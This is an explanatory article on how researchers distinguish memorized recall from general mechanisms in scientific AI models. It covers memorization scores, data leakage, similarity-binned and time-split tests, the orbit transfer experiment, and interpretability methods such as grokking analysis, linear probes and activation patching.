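# Recall or general mechanism: how to tell what lies behind a scientific AI model's correct answers

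## What is the difference between looking up an answer and working it out?

Scientific AI models are computer programs that learn from data to answer questions about nature or mathematics, such as what shape a protein folds into, how a drug molecule sits in its target, or whether a crystal would be stable. A model can reach a correct answer in two broad ways. One is recall, or lookup, in which the model retrieves an answer it learned from the same case, or a very similar one, in its training data. The other is a general mechanism, a computation learned in training that gives right answers across a whole domain, including for cases unlike any in the training data.

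Cognitive psychologists have long made much the same distinction between people who classify a new thing by its resemblance to remembered examples and people who apply a rule. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted the psychologists' experiments to neural networks and found that standard networks tend to classify by resemblance to examples.

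Most scientific AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called weights. During training, an algorithm gives the network many questions with known answers, called the training data, and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those answers. The weights usually stay fixed after that, but the internal activations, which are the intermediate results the layers compute, change with each question. The finished network contains no list of training examples. Whatever it retains of them is spread over millions or billions of weights, so nobody can search it for a stored case as they would search a database.

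Developers therefore keep some questions back from training and test the model on those. Success on these held-out questions is called generalization. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes it as extracting regularities from the training data and applying them to new cases. A held-out question is in-distribution if it is of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs in kind. Comparing a question with its training neighbour, the training example most similar to it under a stated measure, gives a finer indication of how new the question is. The choice of measure matters because two proteins can have quite different sequences but nearly the same shape.

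### A table and a rule

Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 7 + 8 gives 5. If a and b each run from 0 to 9, there are 100 sums a + b. A random 70 of them could be used as training data and the other 30 held back. One possible model is a table that stores the 70 training answers and guesses a random digit for any other sum. Another adds the two numbers and drops the tens digit.

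Both models score 100% on the 70 training sums, so more checking on those sums can't distinguish them. On the 30 held-out sums, the table is right about 10% of the time and the rule 100%.

The same thing happens at a larger scale. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a deliberately built table for addition modulo 113. It holds 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and on the remaining 8,939 its expected accuracy is 1 in 113, or about 0.9%. The rule has not become any longer in going from 10 to 113, whereas a full table has grown more than a hundredfold. Freeborn uses this contrast to define what a table lacks. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest plain listing of the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the length of whatever H leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

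$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

A rule can easily meet this condition, but a table never does, because it is the listing. Compression alone is weak evidence of a general mechanism, though, because a model can also compress its data by using an accidental pattern, such as the background that appears in photographs of one kind of animal.

A lookup table can sometimes answer a question that was not in its training data. Suppose that the table ignores the order of the two numbers, so that a stored 3 + 4 also answers 4 + 3, though it still does no addition. When 4 + 3 is among the held-out sums, 3 + 4 is in the training set about 71% of the time, so this table would score around 67% on the 30 held-out sums instead of 10%. This is why similarity-binned tests report accuracy separately for questions near to and far from the training data.

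### Four points on a scale

Real models usually fall somewhere between a lookup table and a general rule. The scale runs from copying a stored example, to blending several neighbouring examples, to applying a heuristic, to applying a rule that holds across the domain.

**Copying** means giving the answer of one training example, as the order-blind table does. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen, whose *Book of Optics* used it to explain how we recognize objects. Copying can work very well where known cases are dense and similar cases behave alike.

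But a network that has memorized its training data does not necessarily copy the nearest case. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same photographs with random labels, so the networks could learn only the individual pairings. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new ones, they gave confident answers that disagreed with one another and scored near chance. These answers depended on the random weights each network started with. If the networks had all copied the label of the closest training photograph, using the same measure of closeness, they would have agreed on the new photographs too.

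**Blending** combines several neighbours, with the more similar ones counting for more. One standard method, kernel regression, makes this explicit. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, write its prediction for a question x as

$$f(x) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{n} w_\nu K(x, x_\nu),$$

where the sum runs over the n training examples, K measures how similar x is to the example $x_\nu$, and $w_\nu$ is a learned weight. In the modulo-10 problem, a crude blend might average the four sums that differ from the question by one in one number. For 3 + 4 these give 6, 8, 6 and 8, and the average is 7, which is right. For 4 + 5 they give 8, 0, 8 and 0. The average is 4 and the right answer is 9. Blending works where answers change smoothly from case to case and breaks where they jump. The border with rules is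 blurry, since with a suitable K and enough examples a blend can come close to the rule that generated the data.

**A heuristic** is a partial rule that works for a family of cases and fails outside it. "Add and ignore the modulo" is right for 55 of the 100 sums, however far they are from any stored case, and wrong for the other 45. Language models appear to use such rules in ordinary arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a unit in one model that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such units each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

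**A general rule** gives correct answers throughout its domain, which has to be specified. A model with a perfect rule for sums modulo 10 may be useless for sums modulo 11. Testing only on inputs similar to the training data can also make a heuristic look like a rule. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), machines trained on binary addition with inputs of up to ten symbols could learn what the paper calls a "quus", after an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that matches addition only up to a point. The learned operation agreed with addition on the training sums but differed from it on longer ones, especially in the higher binary digits. Training on inputs of up to twenty symbols almost removed the problem, and the resulting rule could add numbers a hundred bits long.

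One model can do all four. A model that used the "just add" heuristic and stored the exceptions in a table would score 100% on the 70 training sums and about 55% on the held-out ones, where it has no stored exceptions to correct the heuristic. Users would often want this mixture. In an example from Farné and colleagues, a language model should turn "jump" into "jumped" by rule and store "went" as an exception. In their mathematical model, a rule generates most training labels and the rest are assigned at random. A network with enough spare capacity can both recover the rule and remember the random labels, though for many kernels the setting that is best for the rule makes recall of the exceptions worse.

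Memorization and rule-based computation can even mix within a single training example. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), each target consisted of a table of numbers computed by a shared rule, followed by a short random suffix that the model could only memorize. With larger training sets, the model fitted the long, rule-generated part before the much shorter suffix. How a model receives information also matters. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, generalized by rule from information stored in their weights during training on artificial data, but almost entirely by resemblance from examples supplied with the question. Larger language models relied more on rules when generalizing from such supplied examples. Whether a model "memorizes or reasons"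 is therefore a clearer question when asked about one answer, or one family of answers, than about the model as a whole.

### Feldman's definition of memorization

The most widely used formal definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* It concerns one training example, i, in a training set S:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \text{ after training on } S] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without } i].$$

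The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A value near 1 means the model gets i right only because i was in the training data, while a value near 0 means it would have got i right anyway. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorized when the value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

In the modulo-10 problem, the pure table scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on each of its 70 entries. The rule scores 1 − 1 = 0, provided that the other 69 sums are still enough to learn it from. The definition separates the two because leaving a sum out of training makes it an unseen case.

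Feldman set out to explain why memorizing could be useful. Many datasets have a long tail of rare types, some of which appear only once. A learning algorithm cannot tell from a single photograph of an odd-looking bird whether it shows a rare species that will turn up again or a freak that never will. Memorizing both kinds of example is safer, because the rare types together make up a good share of future questions.

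The score measures how much one example influences the answer to that same example. It does not identify the mechanism the model will use on a new question. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) came closer to that by measuring how much each training example changes the accuracy on each test example. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found 1,641 strongly linked pairs of training and test images, involving about 3% of the test images. Most of those test images depended strongly on just one training image, and the two usually looked alike. This is good evidence that the model relied on resemblance, but they had to inspect the pictures to see it. The influence number alone would look the same if the training image had supplied the last evidence the model needed to learn a general rule.

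A low score doesn't prove that a model uses a rule either. If we remove 3 + 4 from the order-blind table, 4 + 3 still supplies the answer, so the score is 0, just as it is for real addition. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, showed this effect in a small language model, using a version of the score based on prediction error. Records with near-duplicates in the training data had an average score of 0.50, against 1.41 for unique records, even though the model reproduced the text of the near-duplicated records far more closely (0.36 against 0.07 on a standard measure of overlap with the original). *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that scores also tend to be lower for examples with more near-duplicates in naturally occurring text, with a correlation of −0.39.

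The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Feldman and Zhang estimate that applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained models on random subsets containing 70% of the data and compared the models that had seen an example with those that had not. For ImageNet, this still meant training 2,000 models, which is hardly practical for a system that takes weeks to train once.

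### Why the difference matters in science

Lookup is the right method for some questions. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) take up a distinction between arbitrary facts, such as a novel's year of publication, and systematic facts, such as which of two decimals is larger. No rule gives the year of publication, so a model has to store it. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so a model cannot retrieve it from there.

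Much of the value of scientific AI lies in answering questions that are not close to any in its training data. As Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns*, finding a high-performance material means finding one whose properties fall outside the known range. But the usual test splits the known materials at random, so most test materials have close relatives in the training set. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) describes how models with high accuracy on random splits fail badly on unfamiliar structures or extreme property values.

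Models can fail on molecules that differ only a little from those they were trained on. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. After training on simple carbon chains of two to six atoms, many of the models predicted forces well for chains of seven to thirteen. But when models were trained on molecules that included alcohols and aldehydes, they all failed on carboxylic acids, whose characteristic group of atoms combines those of alcohols and aldehydes. The best model trained from scratch had force errors more than ten times as large as on new arrangements of its training molecules, and energy errors more than a hundred times as large.

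When the researchers mapped the force errors onto one of these acids, the models they examined were accurate along the familiar carbon chain and inaccurate at the new group. The models with the best in-distribution accuracy were not always the most accurate on new molecules, so a good score on the usual test is a poor guide to which model to trust with an unfamiliar compound.

Whether a compound is unfamiliar to a model depends on the training data. Some of the models in the experiment had trained on a huge collection of molecules before the researchers adapted them to the task. Nourollah and colleagues note that the supposedly new acid was probably not new to those models, since small organic molecules of that kind are well within the range of such collections.

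## What can be learned by testing a model from the outside?

Outside tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers choose the questions, and sometimes the training data, and compare the answers with what recall or a general mechanism would produce. The simplest test scores the model on held-out questions, but leakage often makes the score unreliable. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 the two researchers' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

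Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" broadly, to include inputs that give the answer away. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Another had samples from the same patients in its training and test sets, although it claimed to make predictions for new patients. In political science, several papers reported that complex models forecast civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Four of them had leakage that nobody could have found just by reading the papers, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the advantage almost disappeared.

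A clean split is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show how much of a score comes from recall. Researchers have several ways to find that out.

### Scoring near and far questions separately

A similarity-binned test begins by measuring how close each test question is to the training data. For a question x and training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let

$$s(x) = \max_{i} \; \text{sim}(x, x_i),$$

where sim is the chosen measure of similarity. So s(x) is the similarity between x and its training neighbour. The researcher plots accuracy against s(x), along with the accuracy of a baseline that copies the neighbour's answer. If the model works by recall, its accuracy should fall with s(x), roughly in step with the baseline. If it has a general mechanism, its accuracy should stay about level, even where copying fails. The Runs N' Poses benchmark applies this kind of test to models that predict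 how drugs bind.

Suppose that a benchmark has 80 questions near the training data and 20 far from it. One model gets 90% of the near questions and 30% of the far ones right, which makes 72 + 6 = 78 correct answers out of 100. Another model gets 78% of each kind right, so its overall score is also 78%. A chemist whose compounds are all unlike the training data can expect 30% from the first model and 78% from the second. The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. With 50 near and 50 far, the first model would score 60% and the second still 78%. The benchmark also needs a reasonably large number of far questions, because a score of 6 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

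The copying baseline matters because copying can score well. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, studied models that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Developers usually train these models on PDBbind, a collection of about 19,000 protein–molecule complexes, and test them on benchmarks such as CASF2016, which has 285. For each test complex, the researchers found the five most similar training complexes and averaged their measured binding strengths. These averages had a correlation of 0.716 with experiment, which is competitive with some published neural networks. By the researchers' thresholds, 49% of the test complexes had a close match in the training data. A correlation of 0.7 on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model does more than look up similar complexes.

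In *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) built pairs of training and test sets with less and less overlap and retrained the models on each pair, rather than sorting one test set into bins. All the models they tested this way got worse as the overlap fell, but by very different amounts. In predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin, logistic regression's score fell from above 0.9 to 0.5, which is chance level. Three neural networks still scored above 0.7 at the lowest overlap.

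A drop in accuracy on questions far from the training data does not prove recall, since those questions may also be harder. A protein may have few relatives in the database because it is difficult to study, and its structure may be difficult to predict for the same reason. One check is to run a method that never used the training data, such as a physics calculation, on the same questions. If that method's accuracy also falls, at least part of the model's drop is due to difficulty.

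The opposite error occurs when the similarity measure misses a close match in the training data, so a recalled answer is counted as far from that data and looks like generalization. Graber and colleagues describe a test protein and a training protein that have identical binding pockets and three-dimensional structures that score 0.93 out of 1 for similarity. Their sequence identity is only 53%, meaning that about half of their aligned building blocks match. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (2023), which describes another binding model, used a cutoff of 80% sequence identity, so it would have treated these two proteins as different.

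Sometimes testers overlook a kind of similarity between training and test data that affects a model's scores. Ektefaie and colleagues noticed that one network's scores varied widely between training-test splits with the same measured overlap. Most rifampicin resistance comes from mutations in a stretch of 81 DNA letters, and the network tended to do worse when the training and test mutations covered different parts of that stretch, which the overlap measure did not take into account.

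The search for neighbours should also include all the data from the model's earlier training. Across five tasks, Ektefaie and colleagues found that a protein language model generalized best where the task data overlapped most with its original training data, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Five tasks is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the case of the carboxylic acid, which was probably represented in the chemistry models' pretraining data.

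### Splitting the data by date

In a time split, researchers train a model on data from before a certain date and test it on data from after that date. The model can't have stored a result that did not yet exist, provided that the date limit applies to all its training data and to any database it uses. If the later cases are of a new kind, a model that relies on recall should fail on them, while one with a general mechanism should succeed.

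Results published after a model's training cutoff often closely resemble earlier ones. Laboratories test slightly altered molecules on the same proteins, or publish a better measurement of something already known. A time split doesn't remove these near copies because it separates results only by date. Ektefaie and colleagues examined a time split of PDBbind that the developers of EquiBind, a drug-binding model, had used. They found that 76% of the test cases still overlapped with the training data, so a model could do well on most of the test set by copying.

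Later data can include near copies of the training cases, so a good score on it doesn't rule out recall unless the researcher also sorts the later cases by their similarity to the training data. A bad score is ambiguous too, because laboratories may have changed their instruments or moved on to harder problems. But testing on later data without sorting it is sensible for someone who only wants to know how a model will do on next year's ordinary cases, since those will include near copies too.

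### Editing the question

A perturbation test changes the input and checks whether the model's answer changes when the edit alters the question's meaning and therefore the right answer, and stays the same when the edit, such as rewording, keeps the meaning.

| | The answer changes | The answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **The edit changes the meaning** | Expected from a general mechanism, if the new answer is right | A sign of recall |
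| **The edit keeps the meaning** | A sign of recall that depends on the wording | Expected from a general mechanism, but also from recall that tolerates rewording |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used both kinds of edit on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The three language models they tested normally write out their reasoning before answering, but could solve some of the problems without writing any. The models might have calculated those answers internally or remembered them from training. For each problem that a model had solved this way within ten attempts, the researchers made one version with a single number changed and another with different wording.

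When the largest model answered directly, it gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems whose numbers had been changed. This fell to 20% when it could write out its reasoning. It solved 81% of the reworded problems directly and 99% with written reasoning. When the smallest model answered directly in Swahili, it gave the old answer to 52% of the edited problems and solved only 45% of the reworded ones, which looks much more like recall.

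Even the lower figures overstate recall somewhat. A check found that about 10% of the number edits had not changed the right answer, so repeating the old answer was sometimes correct. The scoring could also overstate a model's ability to recalculate, because it recorded only whether the model repeated the old answer. A wrong new answer would score as well as a correct one.

A lookup table can pass both halves of a perturbation test if the edited question is also in the table. In the modulo-10 example, an edit such as changing 3 + 4 to 3 + 5 turns one stored sum into another about 70% of the time. The edited questions therefore need to be absent from the training data, which is harder to guarantee for a language model than for a table of sums. A model may also have stored a solution method for a familiar type of problem and insert the new numbers. This heuristic would pass any test that changes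 only the numbers, so some mathematics benchmarks also alter the structure of known problems.

### Withholding part of the input

If a model calculates an answer, it should need all the information the answer depends on. How strongly a molecule binds to a protein depends on both, so a model that is given only the molecule should predict binding strength badly. If it still does well, it must be using a shortcut, such as remembering how strongly similar molecules bind.

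Graber and colleagues tried this with GEMS, their neural network for predicting binding strength. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in strength. With the protein included, the typical error on CASF2016 was 1.22 units. When they trained versions without any protein information, the lowest reported error was 1.42. That beat several published neural networks and AutoDock Vina, a standard program that scores how well a molecule fits a protein. Averaging the binding strengths of the five training complexes with the most similar molecules, and ignoring the proteins, gave an error of 1.54.

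These molecule-only predictions can't come from calculating how the molecule and protein interact, but they aren't necessarily recall either. Larger molecules tend to bind more strongly regardless of the protein, and a model could have learned that as a heuristic.

It also matters whether the researcher removes the information before or after training. Training a new model without the protein shows how well the benchmark can be solved without it, but the original model may not use the same shortcut. Blanking out the protein in a finished model tests that model directly, but the model was not trained on such inputs and may fail for that reason alone. Even when a large drop in accuracy does show that the model uses the protein, the model could be using it just to find the right stored example.

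### Retraining without the neighbours

A more direct test of recall is to remove the neighbours from the training data, retrain the model and see how its answers change. Feldman's memorization score does this for one example at a time, whereas this test also removes the near copies. If the model relies on recall, its accuracy should fall towards that of a copying baseline that has lost the same neighbours, but if it uses a general mechanism, its accuracy should change little beyond the effect of having less data. Developers have done this in protein folding by retraining OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold, without whole classes of structure.

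Graber and colleagues removed the training complexes that closely resembled a CASF test complex in protein, molecule, position and binding strength, along with those that had nearly the same molecule and a similar strength. These were only 4% of the training data. They removed another 7.8% to thin out clusters of similar complexes. They retrained Pafnucy, an older neural network that had the lowest error on the benchmark when trained on the full data. Its error rose from 1.05 to 1.48, close to the five-neighbour average's 1.65 on the same filtered data. A second network, GenScore, lost much less accuracy, ending with an error of 1.36.

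The smaller amount of data is an unlikely explanation, because in the GEMS experiments, removing 1,451 complexes to thin out the clusters slightly improved the test results.

Retraining also helps to show whether questions far from the training data are simply harder. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close match even in the full training data. GEMS, trained on the full data, had an error of 1.48 on these and 1.22 overall, which implies about 0.88 on the other 141. After training on the filtered data, its error was 1.37 on the same 144 and 1.31 overall, which implies about 1.24 on the other 141. The gap between far and near complexes shrank from about 0.6 to about 0.1 when the near ones' close matches were removed from the training data. So the far complexes may be a little harder, but most of the original gap came from similarity to the training data.

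The filter kept some training complexes that resembled a test complex but bound with a very different strength, because the researchers wanted models to learn from them. These complexes are also the most likely to mislead a model that copies from its neighbours, so the retrained models may look worse on the near complexes than they would if the filter had removed every similar training complex.

Retraining also cannot guarantee that no neighbours remain. According to *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, no similarity cutoff for PDBbind would remove all the leakage and still leave enough training data. On the filtered data, the five-neighbour average still had a correlation of 0.65 with experiment. GEMS reached 0.80, so it had learned something that this average does not capture, but what it learned could be a good heuristic or a better way of combining examples.

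The test is also often impractical. Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain the best published models but succeeded with only two, because others lacked public code, training instructions or public data.

### Using the model for a new task: the orbit experiment

A transfer test checks whether what a model learned for one task helps with another that depends on the same underlying laws. For example, Newton's law of gravity explains the paths of planets and gives the force on them. A model that uses this law to predict orbits should therefore need few examples to learn to predict forces, while a model that relies on stored orbits, or on rules that work only for positions, should have more trouble.

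Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed each planet stayed where it was.

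The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the model had only to predict the strength of the force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

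where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The training data even included two correct force values from each test system. The researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all.

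Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had many separate heuristics instead of one law. The five formulas are better evidence that the model's force predictions follow no consistent law than that the model contains five laws, because a formula search on poor predictions can return almost anything. But the researchers also ran a broader test, in which they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of 100 small datasets. Each dataset had a different simple quantity calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different physical states and different answers for planets in similar states.

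For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a lookup method, which found the two most similar training cases and used their forces. It predicted the forces well, and the formula search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So a model can pass this test by recall if it compares cases by the right physical quantities. The orbit model's failure suggests that it did not readily use those quantities for the new task, whether by lookup or by rule.

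The same paper suggests why a model might do well at its original task without them. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on moves from the board game Othello, and the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all its training required.

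Something similar happens with models that control simulated machines. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions while learning a task, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Some agents scored well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one type of agent, the researchers removed the other learned parts and planned its actions using the predictions alone. Versions that had learned from images then did much worse at the pole task, while versions with accurate predictions did as well as before.

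Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit experiment the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. But later work suggests that the failure had a lot to do with how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, much like a word. At the start of training, the model therefore treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the published model and found that it had learned only a blurred map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances or forces.

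They then trained their own models on simpler orbits, using ordinary coordinates with some noise added. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Those that saw 100 represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, as an ellipse of the kind Johannes Kepler described before Newton, while those that saw only two represented the force almost perfectly instead.

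A failed transfer test therefore can't rule out a general mechanism other than the one the researchers had in mind. A model that fits an ellipse to an orbit it has never seen is applying a rule that holds for any single planet around a sun, even if the rule doesn't involve forces, so Liu, Sanborn and colleagues seem too harsh when they describe ellipse-fitting as effectively memorizing the training distribution. Their experiments don't show that the original model fitted ellipses. Among their own models, the ellipse-fitters predicted orbits more accurately than the force-based ones, and the researchers identified the two methods by examining the networks' internal activations.

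## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

Interpretability means examining a network's internal workings, as Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did to tell ellipse-fitting orbit models from force-based ones. The activations at each layer form a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Many interpretability methods assume that a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, corresponds to one direction or a few.

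These methods are hard to judge on a large model, because nobody knows what they should find. A small network that adds numbers is a better place to start, because researchers have worked out how it adds them.

### A network that adds by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the held-out ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

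The network had learned to add by rotation. A dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, shows how this works for addition modulo 10. To add 7 and 8, the pointer starts at 0 and turns seven tenths of a circle, then another eight tenths. It makes one and a half turns in total and stops at 5. The full turn doesn't change where the pointer stops, so ignoring it is equivalent to dropping the tens digit from 15.

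The network describes a position on the dial by its cosine and sine. For the input a, the first layer produces $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and k is a whole number that sets how far round the dial each step of 1 goes. It does the same for b. If we write $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\phi$ for the angle $w_k b$, the later layers combine the two positions using identities from school trigonometry:

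$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\phi - \sin\theta\,\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\phi + \cos\theta\,\sin\phi$$

Since $\theta+\phi$ is the angle for a + b, this gives the position of the sum without any stored entry for the pair. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to each k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single value of k, the closest wrong answers would score about 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each has different near misses, so the right answer comes out well ahead when the network adds them together.

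This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also tried ablation, which means deleting part of the internal state and measuring the effect. Deleting any one of the five waves from the scores made the error much larger. Deleting any other wave did no harm, and deleting all the others at once cut the error by 70%. The researchers also found ten directions in the middle layer that carry the cosines and sines of the sum. Keeping only those ten halved the error. Deleting them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Together, these results are about the strongest evidence one can get for a general mechanism.

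The same deletions show how the network changed during training. Deleting the five waves should hardly affect the training error if the network is relying on memorized sums, but should raise it a lot if the network is using the rule. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized sums and did not use the five waves. From then until about pass 9,400, deleting the waves raised the training error more and more, although the ordinary training and test errors stayed flat. The network was gradually switching from the memorized sums to the rule. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the remains of the memorized solution disappeared and the test accuracy jumped. Training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, and the rule needs smaller weights than the memorized sums do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

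So at pass 9,000, a held-out test would have suggested pure recall, even though the network had already learned most of the general rule. Tests of a model's answers alone can miss a mechanism when other parts of the network mask its effect.

Tests that look inside a model can also miss a general rule. Networks can also learn multiplication modulo a prime number, but they seemed to use a much messier method that needed waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent mess to the analysis, which had placed the numbers around the dial in order of size. If each number is written as a power of a suitable base and the numbers are placed in order of their exponents, multiplying them means adding the exponents. Modulo 11, for example, 4 is $2^2$ and 8 is $2^3$, so their product is $2^5 = 32$, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. With this arrangement, only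 a few frequencies stand out and the method is again easy to understand. Failing to find a rule is therefore weak evidence of recall, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong one.

A rule found in one network may also be absent from another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that did addition with pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms for the same additions.

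### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many inputs with known labels, such as molecules that do or don't contain an acid group, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then uses a simple fitting procedure to look for a direction w and a constant b that make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for one group and negative for the other, and measures the probe's accuracy on inputs that weren't used in the fitting.

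Some rules require intermediate quantities, as the addition rule needs the cosine of the sum. If a probe can read those quantities even for inputs far from the training data, the model may well be using the rule. If the probe can read the final answer but none of the intermediate quantities, recall becomes more likely, although the model may encode them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

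Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a complicated probe can calculate a property that the model never represented, sometimes even from random noise. They recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes fitted to random activations.

A more serious problem is that a model may contain information without using it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted a probe to the final layer of a language model on trials where the model had answered wrongly. The probe read the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Similarly, in one of the four models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could often read how a word related to a broader category, but changing the directions the probes had found had little effect on the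 words the model predicted.

One way to check is to delete the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The edited state is

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which leaves everything except the part of h that lies along w. If the model gets worse at the task, it was probably using the information, or something that the deletion damaged along with it. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere.

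### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes. In the usual procedure, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input and overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones.

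In the addition network, we could run 50 + 4, save the part of the internal state that represents the 50, and paste it over the part that represents the 3 in a run on 3 + 4. If the network adds, the answer should change from 7 to 54. As with edited questions, this is informative only if 50 + 4 is absent from the training data. We could test the same thing from outside by typing 50 in place of 3, but replacing the internal state also helps show where the network holds the first number and where it combines the two. Researchers use the same method on protein-folding models, swapping internal states between proteins.

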